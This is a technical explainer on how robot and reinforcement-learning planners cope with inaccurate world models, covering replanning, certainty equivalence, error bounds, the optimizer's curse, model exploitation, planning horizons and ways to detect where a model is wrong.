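# Planning when the model may be wrong: updating it, avoiding its unreliable parts, and planning conservatively

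## Planning with a model that may be wrong

In robotics and artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A planning system uses a model that predicts which state of the world will follow from a given action in a given state. It runs candidate plans through the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. For a warehouse robot, the model may be a map and a few equations of motion. In many newer systems, it is a "world model" learned from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of uses of the term, the narrowest of which is a learned rule for the next state paired with a learned predictor of reward.

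No model of this sort is exactly right. *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, gives friction and human behaviour as examples. Both are so hard to model precisely that engineers simplify them, and the simplifications fail in some situations. A planner can correct the model and plan again, keep the model but mark the parts that may be unreliable and plan around them, or look for a plan that works under every plausible model.

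### States, actions and a patch of ice

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger on the grid below. The set-up follows a motivating example in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020), which uses a grid with icy cells.

| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (ice) | 4 (charger) | 5 (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are moves left, right, up and down. A *transition* is one step from a state, by an action, to the next state. The robot's model predicts that every move shifts it by one cell. The *true dynamics*, meaning what in fact follows from each action, agree with the model except on ice, where a sideways move carries the robot two cells. Each move has a *cost* of 1 until the robot reaches the charger. (Much of the literature has the planner maximise *rewards*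 instead, and a reward is just a cost with the sign flipped.)

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the total cost still to come from there, either under a given policy or under the best one. The best value satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + V^*(f(s,a)) \right],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows. The planner can work backwards from the charger: 0 at cell 4, 1 at cell 3, 2 at cell 2, 3 at cell 1. So according to the model the trip takes three moves, straight along the top row. With the ice included, the same calculation gives five, because the robot can now enter cell 4 only from below.

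In most real problems an action can have several outcomes. The standard framework for these is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which a transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ replaces the single next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the planner's objective as the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$,

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right],$$

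where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks the weight of rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value.

The weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead matter to the planner. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Grand-Clément notes that in the original MDP model of the 1950s, $1-\gamma$ was the chance that the whole process stopped after each step, so the process lasted $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner with a poor model does best with an intermediate discount factor, and so an intermediate horizon, and that the best discount factor rises as the model becomes more accurate. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based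 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes up this work.

### Replanning

After a surprise, the robot can check where it has ended up and compute a new plan from there, which is called *replanning*. Control engineers have a systematic version called model predictive control, or receding-horizon control. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. At each time step, the controller measures the state, uses the model to find the best sequence of actions over the next $N$ steps, applies only the first action, and discards the rest. It then measures the state again and solves the problem afresh, so that each action takes the latest measurement into account.

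The method came out of chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up, and engineers could write safety limits, such as limits on temperature, directly into the optimisation. Robots now solve these optimisation problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Gammelli and colleagues claim that virtually all practical optimal control works this way, including systems that compute a trajectory in advance and then track it.

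Replanning can compensate for many small errors. Even with a good model, though, a car that plans only a short way ahead may brake too late, because no safe plan remains by the time the obstacle comes within its planning horizon. A wrong model can cause worse problems. In the ice example, the robot moves right to cell 2, then to cell 3, then moves right again and slides past the charger to cell 5. Its model predicts that one move left will reach the charger, so it moves left and slides back to cell 3, where the model predicts that one move right will reach it. The robot will go back and forth forever, even though each plan is optimal according to the model, because replanning updates the starting point of each plan without correcting the error in the model.

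*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies model predictive control to epidemic policy. It claims robustness only to disturbances in the starting state and to whatever leftover model mismatch the repeated optimisation corrects for. It leaves explicit treatment of uncertain parameters to other techniques.

### Certainty equivalence

Replanning also leaves open which model the planner should use. Usually, the planner uses the best current estimate and treats it as true. This is called *certainty equivalence*, and it is the default against which other ways of handling a doubtful model are compared. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes it as working out the best controller as if all the unknown quantities were known, then replacing those quantities with estimates.

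For a system with linear dynamics, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ plus noise, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action, the planner first finds the matrices $A$ and $B$ that minimise the squared error of the predictions on past data. Then it computes the optimal policy for those matrices. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) defines the rule this way and traces it to papers by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957.

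Certainty equivalence does very well in many settings. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) surveys results for linear systems with quadratic costs, including bounds on regret, the extra cost a controller incurs compared with one that knew the true dynamics. If the initial estimates are accurate enough, the regret of certainty-equivalent control over $T$ steps grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so the extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of those estimates, and the same survey lists the fragility of certainty-equivalent control as one of the reasons engineers developed more robust adaptive methods. *The Adaptive LQ Regulator* (2019) calls it a "fortuitous occurrence" when the certainty-equivalent law turns out to be optimal or stable for an uncertain system, and identifies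 a class of linear systems where this happens.

Planning with a model that may be wrong is difficult partly because actions both move the system towards its goal and produce the data used to learn the model. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named the problem of balancing these two effects *dual control*. A good controller has to probe enough to learn and be cautious enough to stay stable. A certainty-equivalent planner does no deliberate probing because it plans as if its model were already correct.

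### How models go wrong

Sometimes the model has the right form but one number in it is wrong. Vemula and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to pick up an object and set it down elsewhere. The model treats the object as light, so the planner has the arm lift it to a certain height on the way. But the object is heavy, so the joints reach their torque limits and the arm gets stuck. The rest of the model may be correct, in which case using the true mass would fix it.

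A model may have no way to represent ice. Suppose the robot can adjust only one number, the distance it travels per move. It observes moves of 1, 1 and 2 cells, and the best fit is 4/3 of a cell, which is now wrong on dry floor as well. This is *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true dynamics. The state itself may leave out relevant information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an MDP is only as useful as its state is informative, and a state that consists of a cell number holds no information about the floor. Engineers also leave things out on purpose. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention higher-order dynamics that designers ignore to keep the computation simple.

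A model that was once accurate can also become wrong because the system changes. An aircraft responds differently as its altitude and speed change, and a robot arm can lose the use of a joint, which is another of the test cases in Vemula and colleagues. Old data then become a liability because they describe a system that no longer exists, and a planner that averages over its whole history will be slow to detect the change.

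These errors need different repairs, but a single surprise is seldom enough to identify which one occurred. A wrong wheel size, an unmodelled patch of ice or a freshly spilled drink could all make the robot land two cells from where the model predicted. The pattern over many moves is more informative. A wrong wheel size should cause errors everywhere, ice only in certain cells, and a spill in cells where the model used to be accurate.

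### Ignorance and chance

Planners also need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the robot slips on some attempts and not on others, and nothing predicts which, the slipping is random, and a good model represents it as a probability. If the robot does not know what that probability is, it has *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. A robot that has slipped 3 times in 10 tries and one that has slipped 300 times in 1,000 will both estimate a 30 percent chance of slipping. A certainty-equivalent planner treats these estimates the same, even though the standard error is about 14 percentage points for the first robot and 1.4 for the second.

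This holds even for a planner that accounts for noise. *Gaussian behaviors* (2025) describes a controller that averages its cost over an estimated distribution of outcomes, but still classes it as certainty-equivalent because it doesn't account for errors in that estimate.

An example in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) shows how much this can matter. A caterpillar can eat at a weed for a reward of 21 per step, or lose 5 by crawling to a bush. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the bush has food, which would be worth 150 per step. The certainty-equivalent planner averages this to 15 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, which the paper's figures imply, it values staying at the weed at 420 and moving to the bush for good at 280, so it stays and never learns whether the bush has food. If one attempt to eat at the bush would settle the question, the same numbers put the value of going to look, and coming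 back if there is no food, at about 600. If food instead appeared at the bush at random on a tenth of all steps, the average would still be 15, but the planner would learn nothing from a visit, and staying at the weed would be correct.

### Three strategies

In the notation above, the certainty-equivalent planner solves $\max_\pi R(\pi, \hat P)$, where $\hat P$ is its estimate of the transition probabilities. Each of the three strategies changes a different part of that problem.

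Updating changes the model's predictions. The planner replaces $\hat P$ with a new estimate that fits what it has since observed, then solves the planning problem again. In its simplest form, this is still certainty equivalence with a better estimate. On the grid, the robot records that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 5. After its next attempt, it also records that moving left from cell 5 leads to cell 3. It then plans to move down, right and up, and reaches the charger after a total of seven moves.

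A planner that marks and avoids unreliable transitions keeps the model's predictions but penalises or forbids those transitions. The resulting *penalised model* is the original model with a large penalty on the transitions that the planner distrusts. After the same two slips, the robot has marked the same two moves and takes the same seven-move route to the charger. The two strategies produce different routes if somebody moves the charger to cell 5. A robot with a corrected model can then use the slide as a shortcut and make the trip in three moves, while a robot with a penalised model avoids the slide and needs six. The advantage of the penalised model is that the robot only has to learn that its predictions are wrong on the ice, without working out what the ice does.

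Conservative planning changes the objective. The planner draws up an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of models it treats as possible, and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P).$$

A robust planner judges each policy by its result under the worst model in the set, and the policy with the best worst-case result is a *robust policy*. Suppose the set contains a dry grid and the icy one, with the charger back in cell 4. Following the top row takes three moves if the floor is dry but never reaches the charger if it is icy. A route that comes up from cell 9 takes five moves either way, so the robust planner chooses it. That is two fewer moves than the other two robots need on ice, but two more than necessary on a dry floor. The planner can only guard against ice if the set includes an icy model. If every model has a dry floor and the real floor is icy, it slides past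 the charger like the other robots.

The three ideas come from different fields. Updating goes back to adaptive control, which engineers developed in the 1950s for autopilots that had to cope with changes in altitude, speed and flight configuration. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, a version of updating appeared around 1990 with Richard Sutton's Dyna, which learns a model and plans with it as it acts. Avoiding a model's unreliable parts by penalising them is more recent. Vemula and colleagues credit Jiang with a penalised Markov decision process (MDP) for small problems in which the learner can start over after each attempt, and their own method, CMAX, extended the idea to robots that must finish the task in a single attempt. Conservative planning comes from robust control, which became prominent in the 1980s. Its counterpart for MDPs, the robust MDP,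 has been an active field since the mid-2000s.

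## How errors in a model turn into bad plans

The harm a slightly wrong model does depends mainly on how far ahead the planner looks and how many plans it compares. Over a long plan, small errors in single transitions can add up until the predicted result is almost unrelated to the real one. A planner that compares many plans will also tend to pick one that looks good because of the model's errors. These errors therefore don't cancel out over the plans it carries out, even if they would over a random sample.

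### Errors that add up

When outcomes are random, researchers often measure a model's error on one transition by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the robot slips 3 percent of the time and the model predicts 2 percent, the distance is 0.01. Let $d$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose the model's rewards are correct and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

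The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how badly such a model can misjudge the value of a policy. Let $x$ be the largest misjudgement at any state. Part of it comes from the next step. The model sends up to $d$ of the probability to the wrong states, whose values can differ from those of the right ones by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after discounting this part is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. The rest comes from misjudging the states that follow, by at most $x$ again, discounted once. So

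$$x \le \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma} + \gamma x, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad x \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon appears twice in the bound because an error can happen at any of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and can then spoil all the steps after it. For $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is tolerable. For the same model and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing because the value must lie between 0 and 100 anyway.

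Some of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the argument misplaces a fresh $d$ of probability at every step, so that after 150 steps the model would have misplaced 150 percent of it. In fact at least $(1-d)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps, which for $d = 0.01$ is 22 percent after 150 steps. Adding up the discounted rewards on that basis gives

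$$x \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

This comes to 0.83 out of 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 49.7 out of 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

That can't be improved in general, because some models are this bad. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and can use either of two corridors. One is safe, and the other carries a 1 percent chance per trip of a breakdown that ends deliveries for good. The model swaps the two corridors. Its prediction for a single trip through either one is off by at most 1 percentage point, so it would pass most tests. But it leads the planner to pick the risky corridor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the predicted return is 100 and the actual return is about 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the predicted return is 10 and the actual return is 9.2.

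The planner's policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the maximum error in its estimates of policy value, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling even the tight bound on that error gives 99.5, which still allows an almost total loss.

This analysis uses the model's error in the state where its predictions are least accurate. On the icy grid, the model is completely wrong about sideways moves in two cells out of ten, so $d = 1$. The lemma then gives no useful guarantee, even though the model is exactly right in the other eight cells.

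Learned models tend to be accurate on data like their training data and much less accurate elsewhere. In a long prediction, the model's earlier outputs become its inputs, so a small early error can lead to states that weren't in its training data, where the next error is larger. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to limit this buildup of error by training a robot's world model on its own multi-step predictions, which they gradually lengthen from 1 step to 16.

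### The plan with the luckiest error

Suppose a planner chooses among 10 equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It doesn't overrate plans on average, but it picks the one with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 10 such errors averages about 1.54, so the planner overrates its chosen plan by that much on average. With 100 plans, the average is about 2.51. Considering more plans makes the planner overrate its choice more, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

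*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people who take noisy estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the general reason is Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The effect weakens when one option is clearly better, because that option would probably have the highest estimate even without a lucky error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original simulation figures, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved apart.

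A plan can do worse than predicted without being a bad choice. If all 10 plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by choosing the one it overrates most. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, likewise notes that regret depends only on which option the decision maker chooses, not on how inflated the estimate was.

Choosing the plan that the model rates highest does harm when the model judges some plans more reliably than others. Suppose the example also includes one plan that the model judges exactly and that is better than the rest by 1. With 10 uncertain plans, there is an 82 percent chance that the model rates at least one of them above this plan. With 100, it is almost certain. The planner then chooses a plan that is actually worse by 1. Learned models are usually least reliable where they have the least data, so choosing the highest-rated plan tends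 to lead the planner there.

Switching plans only when the new one looks better than the old doesn't protect a planner from errors in its model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies the same problem in loops where language-model systems propose changes and keep the ones that measure well. In one example, a change makes things worse by an amount $e$, and the measurement noise has standard deviation $e$. The error averages zero over all measurements but $1.53e$ over those that lead to acceptance, so when the harmful change is accepted, it looks on average like an improvement of about half $e$.

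More data shrinks random errors like these, but a misspecified model keeps some of its errors however much data it has. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the model is accurate and calibrated, treatments are randomly assigned, and the analyst uses separate samples for choosing and for evaluating, a standard remedy for selection bias. The decision is a treatment level between 0 and 1. If the best level is 0.9, the fitted model recommends 1 and predicts 95 percent of the best achievable outcome, but the true outcome at 1 is zero. The model was accurate over the range of treatments in the data, but optimising led to a treatment level where it was much less accurate.

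### Reversed rankings

*Model exploitation* is a planner's preference for plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it a formal definition in terms of rankings. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $P$. The true dynamics $P$ and a model $\hat P$ are exploitable if there are two policies with

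$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat P}(\pi') > J_{\hat P}(\pi).$$

On the icy grid, the model ranks the route along the top row higher than the route through cell 9, but the robot can reach the charger only through cell 9.

The paper proves that reversals are unavoidable when the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value or the two models rank all policies identically. The policies can be random, such as "go left with probability 0.7". For the proof to apply, the policy set must contain an open subset, which means that around some policy in the set, every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities gives another policy in the set.

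The argument is based on how small adjustments to a policy change its value. Under each model, one direction of adjustment raises the value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the two models rank the original and adjusted policies in opposite orders. To rule out such reversed pairs, the directions must agree everywhere in the open subset. In a finite MDP, the value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to the whole policy space, and the two models must then rank all policies the same way.

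The theorem also holds when the policy set contains only near-optimal policies, or only policies that choose one action almost all the time, so reversals also affect policies that a sensible planner would consider. For a finite list of policies, it is an open question when an imperfect transition model can avoid reversals. Under mild conditions, a finite list always has an imperfect reward function that causes no reversals, but the paper shows by counterexample that the same conditions are not enough for transition models.

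The two policies in a reversed pair may differ in value by only a billionth, so the paper also examines when a model can cause a reversal that matters.

### The safe horizon

Suppose the designer tolerates reversals up to some size $\varepsilon$, and worries only about pairs of policies where reality favours one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. To produce such a pair, the model's errors on the two policies have to total more than $2\varepsilon$. It must then misjudge at least one of them by more than $\varepsilon$. If the tight bound of Lobel and Parr is no larger than $\varepsilon$, this can't happen. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*,

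$$H(\varepsilon, d) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

If the effective horizon is at most $H$, planning cannot produce a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$. When the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 1, the most reward the robot can earn in one step, the formula for $H$ reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's error. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A model that is a hundred times more accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long.

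The horizon grows this slowly with accuracy only if the tolerated loss stays fixed while the highest possible value rises. A loss of 1 is 9 percent of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11, but only 1 percent at a horizon of 101. If a designer instead accepts a reversal worth 10 percent of the highest possible value at any horizon, the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy, from about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 to about 1,100 with an error of 0.0001.

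The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot arm with continuous joint angles. It is also a worst-case result. The two corridors reach the limit, but most models of the same accuracy will do better. And $d$ is the largest error over all states and actions, which is rarely known when the model is learned from data. The formula is more useful for understanding how accuracy and horizon trade off than for setting the horizon on a real robot.

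### What a shorter horizon buys and costs

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit of short horizons as protection against overfitting. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward matters, so with known rewards and no ties the same policy is optimal under every transition model. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become optimal under at least one transition model, so errors in the estimated model can affect the choice of policy in more ways. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of such policies grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

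They prove a bound on the loss from planning with a discount factor $\gamma$ when the task's own discount factor is $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ observations of every action in every state, the loss is, with probability at least $1-p$, at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}},$$

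where $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ counts the policies that could be optimal at $\gamma$. The bracket is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The other term is the cost of the model's errors, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. This trade-off is why an intermediate horizon usually does best.

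The experiments supported this. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 recorded runs of 10 steps each. The best discount factor for planning averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of at most three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. Random problems probably make short horizons look better than they are, because each action can lead to any of five next states and few choices have lasting consequences.

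The pattern also appeared in tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. The simulator was exact, but a limited number of simulations approximates it only roughly. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Designers can use data to choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and checking the resulting policy against a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ at every amount of data, although the check is somewhat biased when the held-out sample is small. No single fixed value did well throughout, as 0.99 led to large losses when there was little data and 0.3 when there was a lot.

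The drawback of a short horizon is that the planner ignores whatever lies beyond it. A robot in cell 1 that plans two moves ahead has no reason to approach a charger three moves away. How much this matters depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a 2016 follow-up, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state, and if it doesn't change them at all, a planner that looks only one step ahead loses no reward.

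In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that the 2015 bounds are loose because they ignore this kind of structure. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using discount factors from 0 to 0.98, where a higher factor means a longer horizon. The longest horizon did best with clean sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate sensor noise. With heavy noise, none of the agents learned the task. The agents used PPO, which learns a policy by trial and error without planning in a model, so these results are only indirect evidence about planners.

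Frequent replanning keeps errors from building up while a robot carries out a plan. If the robot commits to a sequence of 69 moves and $d = 0.01$, the predicted and actual distributions of its final state may overlap by only half. If it instead measures its state and replans after every move, its actual state never differs from its latest prediction by more than one step's error. But replanning doesn't correct the model, so in the two-corridor example the robot would still choose the wrong corridor for every delivery.

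Recent systems therefore combine replanning with short horizons and limits on the search. Crosby and colleagues use a monitor to watch a robot running a trained policy. When progress stalls, a planner searches a learned world model for a short corrective sequence, 10 steps long in their simulated tests, carries out the first part of it, and returns control to the policy. The planner considers only actions close to the policy's proposals, varied in ways that resemble the recorded data, because implausible actions cause errors in the world model that the search can exploit.

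The system raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent on ten simulated manipulation tasks and from 40 to 60 percent on a real arm. These figures measure the monitor, the planner and the restricted search together, so we can't tell from them how much the restriction contributed. Crosby and colleagues claim only that the restriction reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it.

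## How a system can tell where its model is wrong

To correct the model, the planner has to detect which predictions failed. To avoid unreliable transitions, it needs a list of them, and to plan conservatively, it has to choose how wide to make the uncertainty set. A system can get this information from past prediction errors or from signs that a prediction is uncertain.

### Comparing predictions with observations

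The simplest check is to measure the new state $s'$ after each action and compare it with the state $\hat f(s,a)$ that the model predicted. The distance between the two is the *residual*. If it exceeds a threshold, the system records that the model was wrong about that transition. On the icy grid, the model predicts cell 4, the robot lands in cell 5, and the residual is one cell.

Choosing the threshold is harder on a real robot because sensors are noisy. Suppose the noise in the residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With a perfect model, a threshold of 2 cm gives a false alarm on about 1 move in 22, and a threshold of 3 cm on about 1 in 370. But the higher threshold misses small errors. If a wrong wheel size puts the robot 1 cm off on every move, the residual exceeds 3 cm on only about 2 percent of moves. Averaging the residual over 25 moves reduces the standard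 deviation of independent noise to 0.2 cm, so a steady error of 1 cm stands out.

The threshold also depends on the task. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024) sets it at the largest deviation the robot can tolerate or correct.

If transitions are random, one surprising outcome doesn't prove the model wrong, so the system has to compare how often outcomes occur with how often the model predicts them. Suppose the model predicts a 1 percent chance of slipping on each move. One slip in ten moves is unremarkable, but three would happen only about once in 9,000 such runs, so the model is almost certainly wrong.

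If the sensors are accurate, the residual directly measures the model's error. But the robot can compute it only after acting, and it gives no direct information about transitions the robot hasn't tried. LaGrassa and colleagues note that collecting such data can be expensive or dangerous in tasks such as welding and pouring water.

### Disagreement among models

Many systems anticipate errors with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the models converge to the same prediction where there is data and make different predictions elsewhere. The system gives every model the same state and action, and uses the spread of their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

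Usually each member $i$ predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For a single quantity such as position, the variance of the combined prediction of $N$ members is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i^2 \; + \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term is the randomness that the members expect in the world, and the second is their disagreement. If five members predict that a move on an unfamiliar surface will carry the robot 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 cells, the average is 1.1 and the disagreement, as a standard deviation, is about 0.36. On a familiar floor, all five would predict about 1 and the disagreement would be close to zero.

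Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of such measures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They tested six measures on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. Each measure was scored by its rank correlation with the model's errors, which is 1 if the measure puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On data collected by other policies, the standard deviation of the combined prediction scored 0.82 for the runner and 0.79 for the hopper.

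To test the measures under model exploitation, Lu and colleagues also trained policies inside the model without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their trajectories in the true simulator. The correlation stayed at 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the runner. Two measures based on likelihoods were almost useless on the runner, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.02.

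They also tested the measures as alarms for the largest 1 percent of errors. When one of these errors was compared with one other transition, the combined standard deviation was higher for the large error 93 percent of the time. But large errors are rare, so most alarms were still false. The average precision was 0.25, meaning that roughly a quarter of the flagged transitions were large errors, averaged over thresholds. Both simulators were deterministic, so the tests didn't show whether the measures can distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment.

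Later work found that disagreement is better at ranking errors than at estimating their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published five-member ensemble that models a four-legged robot. Across 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one standard deviation as measured by the disagreement, compared with the 68 percent expected from a calibrated normal distribution.

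Singh traced part of the problem to the design. The five members shared most of their network, which limited how their predictions could differ. At each step, the code also gave every member the group's average prediction as its next input, so their predictions couldn't diverge over time. When Singh gave each member its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33 percent. Even one step ahead, errors were larger than the disagreement implied. The data covered one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so how much the problem would harm planning remains unknown.

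An ensemble also can't detect errors that all its members share. Five copies of the misspecified model described earlier, which can adjust only the distance per move, will all predict 4/3 of a cell, so they won't disagree. More data only brings the members closer to the same wrong answer. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) states that agreement indicates accuracy only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

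Berger and colleagues also found a problem in models that work from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. They studied the type used in Dreamer, a family of learning agents, on four simulated control tasks. When a long prediction started from an unfamiliar state, it tended to drift towards latent states that were common in training. Disagreement then fell, even as the prediction moved further from what would have happened. In a model that worked directly with joint positions and velocities, similar predictions became unstable and disagreement rose instead.

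Familiar states are often high-reward states, because a trained policy spends much of its time in them. The drift can therefore make a plan look both safe and high-reward. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for another family of latent models. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions like those of the task policy, but only 0.027 for random actions. A planner that searches widely will consider many unusual actions, so disagreement may be a poor guide to the model's errors on them. In these models, combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

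### Predicting errors from past errors

A system can also use its residuals to train a second model, called a *model deviation estimator*, that predicts how far off the first model's prediction will be. The training data come from the robot's own transitions, with the state and action as the input and the observed residual as the label. A simpler version is a classifier that predicts only whether the residual will exceed the threshold.

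LaGrassa and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate $\mu$ of the error and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for that estimate, which is larger where there is little data nearby. Their system trusts a transition only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a) < d_{\max},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the error threshold and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. With $\beta = 2$, the system is about 98 percent confident that the error is below the threshold, if the estimator is right about its own uncertainty. Suppose $d_{\max}$ is 0.1 and the estimated error is 0.04. The system trusts the transition if $\sigma$ is 0.02, because the sum is 0.08, but not if $\sigma$ is 0.05, because the sum is 0.14.

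This method can catch errors that an ensemble would miss, because it learns from real outcomes. In one plant-watering test, the model was a simple rule: tilting the pourer past 130 degrees releases 15 mL of water, which lands in the container if the pourer is above it. The rule doesn't account for the plant's leaves, and copies of it would all make the same prediction. After training on real pours, the estimator rated the rule as reliable for tilting only in a region above the container and below the leaves.

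A system could also use the same data to correct the model. But estimating the model's deviation is easier, because the estimator predicts a single number instead of the whole next state. LaGrassa and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimating deviations took less data than learning a dynamics model and led to more reliable behaviour.

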